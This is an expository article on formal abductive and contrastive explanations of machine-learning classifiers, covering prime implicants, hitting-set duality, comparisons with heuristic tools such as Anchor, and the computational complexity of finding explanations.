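# Formal abductive explanations of classifiers, and which models allow them to be computed

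## Classifiers, prime implicants and the two kinds of formal explanation

An abductive explanation of a classifier's decision is a minimal set of input features whose values guarantee that decision, whatever values the other features take. Suppose a bank's model turns down a loan, and the applicant's income and existing debt form an abductive explanation. Then no change to the applicant's age, postcode or employment history, in any combination, would have led the model to approve the loan. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features such that changing only these can change the decision. Researchers call both formal explanations because each rests on a proof about the model.

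Most widely used explanation tools work differently. LIME and Anchor, two of the best known, run the model on sampled inputs and infer from the results which features matter. In *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, a survey of the formal approach, Marques-Silva (2022) objects that the output of such tools can be logically unsound, and mentions an explanation that fitted a declined loan application and an approved one equally well. A formal explanation cannot fail in that way, but computing one requires establishing a fact about every possible input, and how hard that is depends on the kind of model. We need exact definitions to judge Kelly and Chockler's 2025 claim that the model has to be monotonic or linear, which would exclude all image classifiers.

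### Classifiers and instances

A classifier is a function that maps a list of feature values to one of a finite set of classes. A feature is an input variable with a stated range of values, such as a yes/no answer, a mark from 0 to 10, or the brightness of a pixel. The feature space 𝔽 is the set of all combinations of these values. With n features, a point in 𝔽 is x = (x₁, …, xₙ), and the classifier is a function κ from 𝔽 to the set of classes. An instance is the input whose classification needs explaining, v = (v₁, …, vₙ), together with its predicted class c = κ(v).

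None of this refers to how κ works inside, so κ could be a decision tree, a neural network or a spreadsheet formula. Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, start from the same observation that even a classifier built from probabilities maps each combination of discrete features to a yes or a no, and that one can study this mapping with logic.

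### Implicants and prime implicants

The simplest case has features that are all 0 or 1 and two classes, also 0 and 1. The classifier is then a Boolean function, and a formula can represent it. Marques-Silva's survey uses this one:

φ = (x₁ ∧ x₂ ∧ x₃) ∨ (x₁ ∧ x₂ ∧ ¬x₃)

The symbols ∧, ∨ and ¬ mean "and", "or" and "not". A literal is a variable or its negation, and a term is a string of literals joined by "and". A term is an implicant of φ if φ is true whenever the term is true.

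The term x₁ ∧ x₂ ∧ x₃ is an implicant of φ because it is one of φ's two halves, but it doesn't need x₃. When x₁ and x₂ are both 1, the left half is true if x₃ is 1 and the right half is true if x₃ is 0, so x₁ ∧ x₂ is itself an implicant. Neither x₁ nor x₂ is an implicant alone, because the other variable could be 0, which would make both halves false. A prime implicant is an implicant that stops being one if any literal is removed. The only prime implicant of φ is x₁ ∧ x₂.

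Prime implicants are much older than machine learning. The logician W. V. Quine used them in 1952 in a method for simplifying Boolean formulas, which Edward McCluskey extended in 1956. Hugh McColl had demonstrated the general principle as early as 1878. Prime implicants can also explain a classifier's output. If φ is treated as a classifier and given the input (1, 1, 1), the prime implicant x₁ ∧ x₂ shows that the first two values are enough to determine the class, whatever the third value is.

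### The two definitions

For features with more than two values, and for more than two classes, the definitions speak of sets of features. A set S of features is sufficient for an instance if

∀x ∈ 𝔽: (xᵢ = vᵢ for every i ∈ S) → κ(x) = c

In words, every input that agrees with the instance on S receives the same class. The literature often calls such a set a "weak abductive explanation". An abductive explanation (AXp) is a sufficient set that stops being sufficient if any feature is removed. Every instance has at least one AXp. The full set of features is sufficient because only the instance itself agrees with the instance on every feature, and removing features until no more can be removed without losing sufficiency gives an AXp.

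For the contrastive explanation, or CXp, take a set T of features and ask whether

∃x ∈ 𝔽: (xᵢ = vᵢ for every i ∉ T) ∧ κ(x) ≠ c

A CXp is a minimal set T of features such that at least one input differs from the instance only in T and receives another class. Marques-Silva reads the AXp as an answer to "Why?" and the CXp as an answer to "Why not?", meaning why the classifier did not return some other class. One can also read the CXp as an answer to "How?", meaning which features someone would have to change to get a different class.

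The first formula begins with "for all" and the second with "there exists", so one counterexample refutes a claimed AXp, and one example shows that changing a set of features can change the class. The two formulas are complements. When the features in any set S are fixed and the rest are free, either the class never changes and S is sufficient, or some input changes it and the free features contain a CXp. To decide which case holds, an algorithm must check whether any completion of the partly fixed input receives a different class. This is the worst-case query, and algorithms compute formal explanations by answering it repeatedly for different choices of S.

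Adding features to a sufficient set leaves it sufficient, because every input that agrees with the instance on the larger set also agrees with it on the smaller one. To confirm that a sufficient set S is minimal, it is therefore enough to try removing each feature on its own, without checking every subset. Marques-Silva calls this property "monotone", and it holds for every classifier. "Upward closure" is a safer name, because people in the field also argue about whether explanations require monotonic classifiers, which are classifiers whose class, in a fixed order of classes, never falls when a feature value rises.

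### A student's grade

Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues (2021), in *Explanations for Monotonic Classifiers*, work through a classifier small enough to check by hand. It predicts a student's grade from four marks, each between 0 and 10: a quiz (Q), an exam (X), homework (H) and an optional research project (R), which counts as 0 if the student opts out. The score is

score = max(0.3Q + 0.6X + 0.1H, R)

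A score of 9 or more earns an A, 7 a B, 5 a C, 4 a D and 2 an E; anything lower is an F. The student has (Q, X, H, R) = (10, 10, 5, 0). The weighted sum is 3 + 6 + 0.5 = 9.5, and the missing project does not change the score, so the grade is an A.

If Q and X are fixed at 10, they contribute 3 + 6 = 9 to the sum. The homework mark can only add to that, and the project mark matters only if it is larger than the sum, so the score is at least 9 for every value of H and R. The set {Q, X} is therefore sufficient for an A.

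If the quiz mark Q drops to 0 and the other three features keep their values, the score is 6 + 0.5 = 6.5, a C. Those three features together therefore don't guarantee the A, so every sufficient set must contain Q. Similarly, if only the exam mark X drops to 0, the score is 3 + 0.5 = 3.5, an E, so every sufficient set must also contain X. Since Q and X are sufficient by themselves, {Q, X} is the only abductive explanation.

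The same two calculations also give the contrastive explanations. Lowering the quiz mark to 8 gives a score of 2.4 + 6 + 0.5 = 8.9, which changes the grade from an A to a B, so {Q} is a CXp. Lowering the exam mark to 9 also gives 8.9 (3 + 5.4 + 0.5), so {X} is a CXp too. Homework and project cannot change the grade, even together, because the score never falls below 9 while Q and X stay at 10. Any set of features that can change the grade must therefore include Q or X, so {Q} and {X} are the only contrastive explanations.

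In the example, full marks on the quiz and exam with no homework just meet the threshold of 9 for an A. If an A required 9.2, they would fall short, and the abductive explanation would grow to {Q, X, H}. Homework carries a tenth of the weight, but it would enter the explanation on the same footing as the exam, because an AXp lists the values needed for the guarantee without ranking them.

If the student also scores 10 on the project, with the original boundary, there are two abductive explanations. One is {R}, because a project mark of 10 secures the A by itself, and the other is still {Q, X}. The student now loses the A only if both routes fail, so the contrastive explanations become {Q, R} and {X, R}. A hitting set of a collection of sets contains at least one member of each set. Building on Raymond Reiter's work on diagnosing faulty systems, Alexey Ignatiev and co-authors proved in 2020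 that the AXps of any instance are exactly the minimal hitting sets of its CXps, and vice versa. Anyone with the complete list of one kind can therefore, in principle, derive the complete list of the other.

### Two names for one object

Marques-Silva traces formal explainability in machine learning to two research teams that worked independently. They used different approaches to arrive at the same concept, which is why it has two names.

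Shih and colleagues approached explanation through Boolean functions and introduced the term "PI-explanation", where PI stands for prime implicant. They worked with Bayesian network classifiers, which compute the probability of a class and output yes if that probability passes a threshold. Their method converts such a classifier into a decision diagram, a graph that gives the same output as the classifier on every input, and extracts from it the prime implicants that agree with the instance. One of their example classifiers decides university admission from four yes/no features: work experience (W), first-time applicant (F), entrance exam passed (E) and a good grade average (G). An applicant with all four is admitted, and that decision has three PI-explanations, {W, G}, {W, F, E} and {F, E, G}.

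All three sets are subset-minimal, but only {W, G} is smallest, meaning that it has the fewest features. If any one feature is removed from {W, F, E}, for instance, the classifier rejects some applicant who matches the rest. Shih and colleagues refer to the "smallest" subset in their introduction, but their formal definition requires only subset-minimality, and that has become the standard meaning. A single prediction can also have many explanations. Shih and colleagues found 30 PI-explanations for one prediction by a classifier that predicts the party of a member of the US House of Representatives from 16 votes. The two shortest fixed nine votes each.

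*Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) approaches explanation through abduction, which Charles Peirce described as a distinct form of reasoning. Abduction goes from an observation to hypotheses that would account for it, as a doctor goes from symptoms to a disease. The logical version starts with a background theory, a set of candidate hypotheses and an observation. The task is to find a minimal subset of the hypotheses that is consistent with the theory and, together with it, entails the observation.

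To apply this to a classifier, let M be a set of constraints that encodes the model, let the hypotheses be the statements "feature i has the value vᵢ", and let the observation E be the class that the instance received. An abductive explanation is then a minimal selection C of those statements that meets two conditions:

1. C and M do not contradict each other.
2. C ∧ M ⊨ E, where ⊨ means "entails".

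The first condition comes for free, because the instance itself is an input that satisfies both C and M. As for the second, if C and M together guarantee E, then C by itself guarantees the statement "if M, then E", and the reverse holds as well. So the condition is the same as

C ⊨ (M → E)

which is the definition of an implicant, with M → E in the place of φ. A minimal C is a prime implicant. The abductive explanation and the PI-explanation are therefore the same thing, and the choice between the names is mostly a matter of which team's papers one has been reading.

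The two definitions differ slightly in scope. Shih and colleagues defined PI-explanations for yes/no decisions and remarked that the definition extends to features with more than two values. Ignatiev and colleagues allowed integer and real-valued features from the start, and any model that can be encoded as constraints for an automated solver (they tried it on small neural networks). Quine's prime implicants belong to a function as a whole, but an explanation must also agree with one particular instance. The function here is "the classifier returns class c", so a rejected applicant's explanations are prime implicants of rejection. In the admissions example, an applicant who has work experience and is applying for the first time, but failed the exam and has a poor grade average, has exactly one explanation, which combines the "no" on E with the "no" on G.

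### Terms for the cost of computation

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of its input size n, such as n² or n³. NP is the class of yes/no problems for which every "yes" answer has a certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time, and co-NP is the class for which every "no" answer has one. A SAT solver is a program that decides whether some assignment of 0s and 1s to the variables of a Boolean formula makes it true. This problem is NP-complete, meaning that it is in NP and an algorithm can translate every other problem in NP into it in polynomial time.

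The worst-case query is in NP, provided that the classifier runs in polynomial time and each feature value has a short description. If some completion of a partly fixed input receives a different class, that completion is the certificate, and running the classifier on it once checks the claim. Deciding whether a set of features is sufficient is the complementary problem, so it is in co-NP. A counterexample quickly proves that a set is not sufficient, but there may be no comparably short proof that a set is sufficient.

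Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem, and most computer scientists expect that none exists. But this concerns the worst case, and the instances that arise in practice can be much easier. Marques-Silva reports that modern SAT solvers routinely decide formulas with millions of variables and tens of millions of clauses (literals joined by "or"). He lists the belief that computationally hard problems can't be solved at scale among the misconceptions of machine-learning research. So even when explaining a family of classifiers is proven to be NP-hard, it may still be feasible to compute explanations for a particular model in that family.

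## What an abductive explanation guarantees and what it leaves open

An abductive explanation lists feature values from an instance and guarantees that the classifier assigns the same class to every input that shares them. It also guarantees that no listed feature is redundant. Both guarantees are exact and cover all possible inputs, including those unlike anything in the training data.

Inputs with different classes therefore never have compatible explanations. If a third applicant could match both the AXp for one applicant's approval and the AXp for another's refusal, the model would have to both approve and refuse the third applicant. Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, call this property coherence. They illustrate a violation with two explanations: a mouse is a mammal because it milks its young, and an eagle is not a mammal because it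 lays eggs. A platypus does both, so at least one of the explanations must be wrong.

### Limits of the guarantee

The guarantee covers only the model's predictions. If a bank's model has learned a spurious link between a postcode and default, the postcode alone may be an AXp for a refusal. That would prove that the model refuses every applicant with that postcode, but it would not be evidence that any of them would default.

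An AXp also does not show that its features are necessary for the decision. It shows only that if any one of them is removed from the set, the rest no longer guarantee the decision. In the grade example, a student who also scores 10 on the research project has {R} as an AXp, but would still get an A without the project because of the quiz and exam scores.

A decision can also have a huge number of AXps. For example, a visa system might have 20 requirements, each of which an applicant can meet with either of two documents. If an applicant submits all 40 documents, any choice of one document per requirement is an AXp, and there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 such choices. If a tool returns only one AXp, which one it returns depends on the order in which the algorithm tries to drop features. Real models can have far fewer AXps. Marques-Silva and colleagues listed every AXp for two small monotonic models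 and found averages of 1.03 and 5.64 per instance.

Finally, an AXp ties each listed feature to a single value, which can make the reason look narrower than it is. *A New Class of Explanations for Classifiers with Non-Binary Features* (Ji and Darwiche, 2023) describes an overweight patient, aged 55 or over with blood type A, whom a classifier judges susceptible to a disease. Her age and blood type form an AXp. But the classifier would have reached the same result for blood type B, so Ji and Darwiche would report "55 or over, with blood type A or B", which uses the same two features but covers more patients. They call this a general sufficient reason.

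Contrastive explanations have a similar weakness. Susan's weight and blood type form a CXp, but only some changes to them would alter the result. Normal weight and type AB would alter it, but underweight and type B would not. Ji and Darwiche's general version specifies sets of values, and moving outside those sets always changes the decision. These differences matter only for features with more than two values, because allowing a yes/no feature a second value removes any restriction on it.

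### Why each kind of explanation determines the other

Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) proved the hitting-set duality between AXps and CXps in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*. By definition, for any set S of features, either S is sufficient or the features outside S contain a CXp, but not both. This fact alone is enough for a short proof of the duality.

1. A sufficient set S meets every CXp, which means that it shares a feature with each of them. If it missed one, that CXp would lie entirely outside S, and S would not be sufficient.
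2. A set S that meets every CXp is sufficient. Otherwise the features outside S would contain a CXp, and S would miss it.
3. The sufficient sets are therefore exactly the sets that meet every CXp. The AXps are the minimal sufficient sets, so they are the minimal hitting sets of the CXps.
4. For the other half, take any set T. Changing features in T can change the class exactly when the features outside T are not sufficient. By upward closure, that happens exactly when they contain no AXp, which means that T meets every AXp. The CXps are the minimal sets T of this kind, so they are the minimal hitting sets of the AXps.

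Ignatiev and colleagues instead combined the instance's feature values with the statement that the model returns some other class, which gives a contradiction. The AXps are the minimal sets of feature values that keep the contradiction, and the CXps are the minimal sets whose removal resolves it. Reiter had already established the hitting-set relation for such sets in the 1980s, so the theorem followed immediately. The translation also let researchers compute explanations with many existing algorithms.

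The duality can be used to check whether a list of explanations is complete, and an example in the same paper fails this check. A decision tree predicts whether a user will read or skip a text. The user skips long texts, reads short ones that start a new thread, and reads short follow-ups only if the author is known. The instance is a short text by a known author in a new thread, and the prediction is "reads". Ignatiev and colleagues give {length, thread} as the only AXp. If it were the only one, {thread} would be a CXp, and turning the text into a follow-up could change the prediction. But the author is known, so the prediction would still be "reads". The missing AXp is {length, author}, and the CXps are {length} and {thread, author}.

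Having both families also helps because one can be much easier to read than the other. In the visa example, the million AXps correspond to just 20 CXps, each consisting of the two documents for one requirement. Similarly, *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) proves that an algorithm can list all the CXps of any decision tree's prediction in polynomial time, which is not true of the AXps.

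The duality also identifies the necessary features, which are those that belong to every AXp. A feature is necessary exactly when it forms a CXp by itself, that is, when changing it alone can change the class. Marques-Silva also notes that a feature belongs to some AXp exactly when it belongs to some CXp. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2022), in *Delivering Trustworthy AI through Formal XAI*, think checking whether a feature appears in any explanation is crucial for fairness, for instance when the feature is gender and the decision is a declined loan. If gender appears in no explanation, then whenever changing it together with other features would reverse the decision, changing only the other features could reverse it too. But the model could still disadvantage women through features that correlate with gender, since the guarantee doesn't cover correlations in the world.

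### Anchor, LIME and SHAP

LIME and SHAP approximate the model with a simpler one and give each feature a weight. Anchor returns a set of features such that sampled inputs matching the instance on those features nearly always receive the same class. An Anchor rule therefore has the same form as an AXp, and one can test directly whether it holds for every input.

Marques-Silva and colleagues ran this test on the two monotonic models mentioned above, a decision tree for the Bankruptcy Risk dataset and a tree ensemble for PimaMono, a monotonic subset of the Pima diabetes data. A rule is sufficient exactly when it contains an AXp, and they had the complete list of AXps for each instance, so they could determine with certainty whether each rule was sufficient. For 25 of the 39 Bankruptcy Risk instances (64.1%) and 13 of the 69 PimaMono instances (18.8%), some input in feature space matched Anchor's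 rule but received a different class.

The correct explanations, the AXps, were about as short as Anchor's rules. They averaged 2.0 features on Bankruptcy Risk, compared with 2.18 for Anchor, and 1.27 on PimaMono, compared with 1.26. Anchor also ran the classifier far more often to produce its rules.

Both models are small, and a rule fails the test if it has one counterexample anywhere in feature space, however unlikely that input is. Anchor aims for high accuracy on sampled inputs, so a rule can fail this test and still meet Anchor's own standard. I think the failure rates are good evidence against reading an Anchor rule as a guarantee, but weak evidence about how often the rules mislead people in practice.

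Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019) found similar results for boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*. On most of their datasets, the heuristic explanations for the vast majority of instances were inadequate when judged over the whole feature space. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev report that for some datasets and models, explanations that fit two different classes occurred with a frequency of up to 99.7%.

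The comparison is less direct for SHAP, because it assigns weights to features and doesn't present any set of them as sufficient. Ignatiev and colleagues found a strong correlation between SHAP's output and contrastive explanations, which suggests that a high SHAP weight is better read as a sign that changing the feature could change the prediction than as a sign that the feature was sufficient for it.

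All of these tests count inputs that could never occur. Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022) excluded impossible combinations of values in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* and found that the estimated correctness of SHAP, LIME and Anchor could improve significantly. Impossible inputs also cause problems for formal explanations.

### Impossible inputs

A formal explanation has to hold for every combination of feature values, including combinations that no real case could have. This can make explanations longer than necessary. Yu and colleagues give an example from a census dataset, where a model predicts that a married man with a high-school education and a sales job earns at least 50,000 dollars. The only AXp is {education, marital status, occupation, relationship}, where his value for "relationship" is "husband". Marital status is included only because the feature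 space contains husbands who are not married. For the same reason, marital status is a CXp by itself, even though changing it alone would make him an unmarried husband.

The natural reply is to restrict the guarantee to possible inputs. If C(x) means that the input x satisfies all known constraints, then a set S is sufficient under constraints if

∀x ∈ 𝔽: (C(x) ∧ xᵢ = vᵢ for every i ∈ S) → κ(x) = c

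With the constraint that husbands are married, marital status drops out of the explanation above and is no longer a CXp. Cooper and Amgoud prove that every ordinary AXp contains an AXp under the constraints, so adding constraints never forces an explanation to grow. The worst-case query also stays in NP if the constraints can be checked in polynomial time, because a counterexample is still a single input.

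Yu and colleagues extract the constraints from the training data, using if-then rules that have no exceptions in that data. But a rule can hold throughout a dataset and still be false in the world, and an explanation that relies on it could then fail for a real person whom the rule excludes. The researchers therefore also report which rules each explanation relied on, so that people can check them.

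Cooper and Amgoud argue that removing impossible inputs is not enough, because constraints also create dependencies between explanations. Suppose only women can be pregnant, and a model returns "yes" for anyone who is a woman or is pregnant. For a pregnant woman, {woman} and {pregnant} are both AXps under the constraint. But {pregnant} is redundant, because {woman} already covers everyone who is pregnant.

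Constraints can even produce explanations with features that the model doesn't use. If a model uses only pregnancy status and returns "no" for anyone who isn't pregnant, the constraint that men aren't pregnant makes {man} an AXp for any man. This explanation is logically correct, but it is a poor account of how the model works because the model doesn't use gender.

There can be many such extra explanations. In an example based on a construction by Cooper and Amgoud, a model takes eleven binary features and returns the value of the eleventh. A constraint makes the eleventh feature 1 exactly when at least five of the other ten are 1. When all eleven features are 1, any five of the first ten form an AXp under the constraint. This gives 252 AXps in addition to the one containing only the eleventh feature.

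Cooper and Amgoud solve this by keeping an explanation only if no other sufficient set covers all the same possible inputs and some more. This leaves {woman} in the first pregnancy example, {not pregnant} in the second, and the eleventh feature in the last example.

Testing whether a set is sufficient is co-NP-complete, but testing whether it also meets this coverage condition is Π₂ᵖ-complete, and most computer scientists believe Π₂ᵖ is strictly harder than co-NP. Roughly, the algorithm must consider every rival explanation and look for a reason to reject each one, and that search may itself be hard. Finding one explanation that meets the condition in a model with n features takes up to n tests of the coverage condition.

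Checking explanations against only a sample of possible inputs takes less computation. With m inputs in the sample, Cooper and Amgoud's algorithm finds a subset-minimal explanation in time proportional to mn², even without access to the model's internals. But the guarantee then covers only the sample. They give a model that returns 1 if features 1 and 2 are both 1, or if features 3 and 4 are both 1. In their sample of six inputs, feature 2 is 1 whenever feature 1 is, so {feature 1} passes as an explanation, although it isn't sufficient over all possible inputs. The guarantee of coherence is also lost, so the platypus problem returns. Distance-restricted explanations, which researchers use for image networks, instead cover every input within a stated distance of the instance.

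### Length and probabilistic explanations

The definition of an AXp does not limit its size, but people can keep only a few items in mind. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev accept this as a limitation of the formal approach. A smallest explanation is harder to compute than a subset-minimal one, and they report that searching for one has not shortened explanations much in experiments. AXp sizes vary a lot. Those in the comparison with Anchor averaged two features or fewer, while the shortest explanations for the congressional voting classifier fixed nine of the 16 votes.

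Probabilistic explanations shorten the list by allowing exceptions. A set S qualifies if

Pr(κ(x) = c | xᵢ = vᵢ for every i ∈ S) ≥ δ

Among inputs that agree with the instance on S, the share that receives the same class is at least a threshold δ, such as 95%. If δ is 1 and every combination of discrete values has a positive probability, this condition is the same as ordinary sufficiency.

Suppose a form has a signature box and two digits from 0 to 9. A classifier accepts the form if it is signed and the digits are either both zero or both non-zero. For a signed form with two zeros, the only AXp contains all three features, because freeing either digit allows one zero and one non-zero digit, and freeing the signature box allows an unsigned form.

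Suppose δ is 80% and all combinations of values are equally likely. If only the signature is fixed, the classifier accepts 82 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, so {signature} qualifies and the explanation shrinks from three features to one. But if the first digit is also fixed at 0, the classifier accepts only when the second digit is 0, and the share of accepted combinations falls to 10%. Upward closure therefore fails for probabilistic explanations, because adding a feature to a qualifying set can produce a set that doesn't qualify.

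Algorithms that confirm minimality by trying to remove one feature at a time rely on upward closure. Suppose such an algorithm starts with all three features of the form. Removing either digit lowers the share to 10%, and removing the signature lowers it to 50%, so the algorithm stops and returns all three features, even though {signature} alone would be enough. This set is locally minimal, meaning no single feature can be removed, but it isn't subset-minimal.

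Finding a truly minimal set is much harder. An algorithm must search through sets of features and compute, for each one, what share of all completions receives the class. For classifiers in the form of Boolean circuits, deciding whether a qualifying set of a given size exists is NP^PP-complete. Problems in NP^PP combine a search with a counting problem at every step. In *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations*, Izza, Huang and colleagues (2022) consider problems this hard almost certainly out of reach for automated reasoners.

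They therefore settle for locally minimal sets, which they can compute in polynomial time for decision trees. In their experiments, these sets were usually subset-minimal, so the form above is closer to a worst case than to a typical one. Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva (2024) have since proposed more efficient algorithms for the same purpose in *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations*.

These shorter explanations still lack the original guarantee. With any threshold below 100%, an approval and a refusal can again have explanations that fit the same applicant. The probabilities also depend on the assumed likelihood of each input. If every combination of feature values is treated as equally likely, impossible inputs affect which explanations meet the threshold.

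## The general procedure and its cost for an arbitrary classifier

One procedure finds an abductive explanation for any classifier, as long as we can answer the worst-case query of whether any completion of a partly fixed input receives a different class. It starts with every feature fixed at the instance's value and tries to free the features one at a time.

### The deletion algorithm

1. Let S be the set of all features.
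2. Choose a feature i in S that the algorithm hasn't tried yet. Free it, keep the rest of S fixed, and run the worst-case query.
3. If no completion receives a different class, remove i from S. Otherwise, keep i in S permanently.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the algorithm has tried every feature. S is then an AXp.

An example classifier in Marques-Silva's 2022 survey decides whether an animal is a dolphin from its gills (yes or no), teeth (few or many), beak (yes or no) and length (3, 4 or 5). It is a decision list, which means that the first rule that applies determines the class:

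- If the animal has gills, it is not a dolphin.
- Otherwise, if it has many teeth, it is a dolphin.
- Otherwise, if its length is 4, it is not a dolphin.
- Otherwise, it is a dolphin.

The instance has no gills, few teeth, a beak and a length of 5, so the last rule classifies it as a dolphin. If the algorithm tries the features in the order above, it runs four queries:

- **Gills:** an animal with gills is not a dolphin, so this feature stays.
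- **Teeth:** without gills and with a length of 5, the animal is a dolphin whether it has few teeth or many, so this feature goes.
- **Beak:** no rule mentions the beak, so it goes too.
- **Length:** an animal with few teeth and a length of 4 is not a dolphin, so this feature stays.

The result is {gills, length}. The algorithm needed four queries, although four features have 16 subsets.

For the student from the grade example who also scored 10 on the project, the explanation depends on the order in which the algorithm tries the features. If it tries the project mark last, it frees the other three marks and returns {R}. If it tries the project mark first, it frees that mark and returns {Q, X}.

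The algorithm can also start from any smaller sufficient set. For example, one query can test whether an Anchor rule holds for every input. If it does, the deletion algorithm can start from the features in the rule and remove any redundant ones. Marques-Silva traces the deletion algorithm to the computer scientist Leslie Valiant and mentions that some authors find it implicit in nineteenth-century work.

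### Why one pass is enough

The algorithm can keep a feature permanently after a single test because of upward closure, the property that adding features to a sufficient set leaves it sufficient. The algorithm may free many other features after that test, but this cannot make the kept feature redundant.

Let W be the set that the algorithm returns. W is sufficient, because the full set of features is sufficient and the algorithm removes a feature only if the remaining features are still sufficient. It remains to show that no proper subset of W is sufficient.

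1. Take any feature i in W, and let S be the set that the algorithm held when it tested i. The algorithm kept i, so S without i was not sufficient.
2. The algorithm only ever removes features, so W lies inside S, and W without i lies inside S without i.
3. If W without i were sufficient, upward closure would make S without i sufficient too, which contradicts step 1. So W without i is not sufficient.
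4. Any smaller set inside W lacks at least one feature i, and therefore lies inside W without i. If it were sufficient, upward closure would make W without i sufficient, which contradicts step 3.

W is therefore subset-minimal, and the algorithm runs exactly one query per feature. The proof requires no assumptions about the classifier, so it holds for both neural networks and decision lists.

Without upward closure, the search itself becomes hard, even if each test is easy. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, show this for probabilistic explanations, which allow a certain share of exceptions, when a stored dataset supplies the probabilities. Computing the share of exceptions for one set of features then takes only a pass through the data. But for neural networks and tree ensembles, they prove that no polynomial-time algorithm finds a subset-minimal probabilistic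 explanation of a single prediction unless P = NP. The sample-based explanations of Cooper and Amgoud avoid this problem because they allow no exceptions. Fixing more features can only remove matching inputs from the sample, so a sufficient set stays sufficient when it grows.

Bassan and colleagues also found that averaging restores the missing property. A global explanation is a set of features that, on average over all inputs, preserves the prediction with at least a given probability. Adding a feature to the set never lowers this average, so a deletion algorithm works. With a stored dataset, the algorithm runs in polynomial time for any model that computes its predictions in polynomial time. However, a global explanation describes which features the model relies on in general and doesn't explain why a particular applicant was unsuccessful.

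### Contrastive explanations and faster searches

To find a CXp, the algorithm instead starts with all features free and in the set T, then fixes them to the instance's values one at a time. If the class can still change with a feature fixed, the algorithm removes that feature from T. Otherwise, it frees the feature again and keeps it in T. A CXp exists only if some input receives a different class from the instance.

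In the dolphin example, the algorithm can fix gills, teeth and beak in turn, because an animal with few teeth and a length of 4 is not a dolphin, so the class can still change. Fixing the length as well would leave nothing free, so the CXp is {length}. In the reverse order, the algorithm returns {gills}. The proof of minimality is the same as before, because a set of features that can change the class can still do so when more features are added.

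When the query for a CXp finds an input with a different class, the features in which that input differs from the instance are enough to change the class, so the algorithm can discard all the others from T at once.

Testing features in blocks can also save queries when searching for an AXp. For a fixed feature order, if the algorithm can free the first 40 features together without letting the class change, it can also free the first 20, by upward closure. A binary search can therefore find the longest block at the front of the list that the algorithm can free. The next feature has to stay fixed, and the search continues with the features after it. This gives the same AXp as the deletion algorithm for this order.

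With 1,000 features, each binary search takes at most 10 queries. If the AXp contains five features, the algorithm needs at most six searches, one for each of the five and one for the rest of the list. That makes at most 60 queries, compared with 1,000 for testing each feature separately. If the AXp contains hundreds of features, the searches can take more queries than separate tests. QuickXplain and Progression, which Marques-Silva lists as alternatives to deletion, test features in blocks in more refined ways.

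### The cost of the worst-case query

These algorithms spend nearly all of their running time on worst-case queries, since their only other work is adding and removing members of a set. If a family of classifiers has a polynomial-time method for answering these queries, finding an AXp or a CXp takes polynomial time too. For monotonic classifiers, for instance, two evaluations of the model are enough to answer each query.

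For other models, the usual approach is to translate the query into a formula and give it to an automated solver. In the dolphin example, an animal is not a dolphin exactly when this formula is true:

gills ∨ (few teeth ∧ length = 4)

To test whether {gills, length} is sufficient, the solver searches for a way to make the formula true with no gills and a length of 5. Both halves of the formula are false for these values, so there is no solution, and the set is sufficient. To test {length} alone, the solver fixes only the length at 5. An animal with gills now makes the formula true. This solution is a counterexample, so {length} is not sufficient.

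The translation requires white-box access because it uses the classifier's rules, and the solver may still have to search a huge number of combinations. For classifiers in general, testing sufficiency is co-NP-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems in co-NP. Cooper and Amgoud add that finding one AXp takes at most a polynomial number of calls to a SAT solver, which the deletion algorithm achieves.

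A short argument explains the hardness. Take any Boolean formula ψ with variables x₁, …, xₙ, and suppose we want to know whether some assignment makes it true. First check the assignment where every variable is 0. If that makes ψ true, we have the answer. If not, add a feature y and build this classifier:

κ(x, y) = ψ(x) ∨ y

The instance has 0 for every feature, so its class is 0. Setting y to 1 always gives class 1, so every sufficient set must contain y. With y fixed at 0, the class can change only if some assignment makes ψ true. There are therefore two cases:

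- If no assignment makes ψ true, {y} is sufficient, and it is the only AXp.
- If some assignment does, {y} is not sufficient, and every AXp contains at least one more feature.

A fast test of whether {y} is sufficient would therefore solve the satisfiability problem for every formula. So would a fast algorithm for finding even one AXp, since we could check whether it returned {y}. Seeing the whole formula doesn't help, because no known algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether an arbitrary formula has a solution.

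An AXp must also be minimal. Once we know that S is sufficient, we can give a short proof of minimality by giving, for each feature in S, one input that agrees with the instance on the rest of S but receives another class. A bank could use these inputs to quickly convince an applicant that no feature in an explanation is redundant.

Deciding whether a given set is an AXp therefore combines a co-NP question with an NP question. The class of such problems is called Dᵖ, and this one is among the hardest in it. To see why, take two formulas φ and ψ with separate variables, where ψ is again false when all its variables are 0, and build

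κ(x, z, y) = ψ(x) ∨ (y ∧ φ(z))

For the all-zeros instance, {y} is sufficient exactly when ψ has no solution. In that case, y is redundant exactly when φ also has no solution. So {y} is an AXp exactly when φ has a solution and ψ has none. Deciding this for arbitrary pairs of formulas is the standard Dᵖ-complete problem.

### How the cost depends on the model

These results concern classifiers in general. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, compared three families with binary features and two classes:

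- **Free binary decision diagrams** are graphs of yes/no tests in which no path tests the same feature twice. They include decision trees.
- **Perceptrons** are linear classifiers, which add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold.
- **Multilayer perceptrons** are neural networks. The ones in this comparison use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with 0.

| Question | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Multilayer perceptrons |
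|---|---|---|---|
| Is this set sufficient? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | co-NP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient set with at most k features? | NP-complete | Polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Can changing at most k features change the class? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| How many completions receive class 1? | Polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

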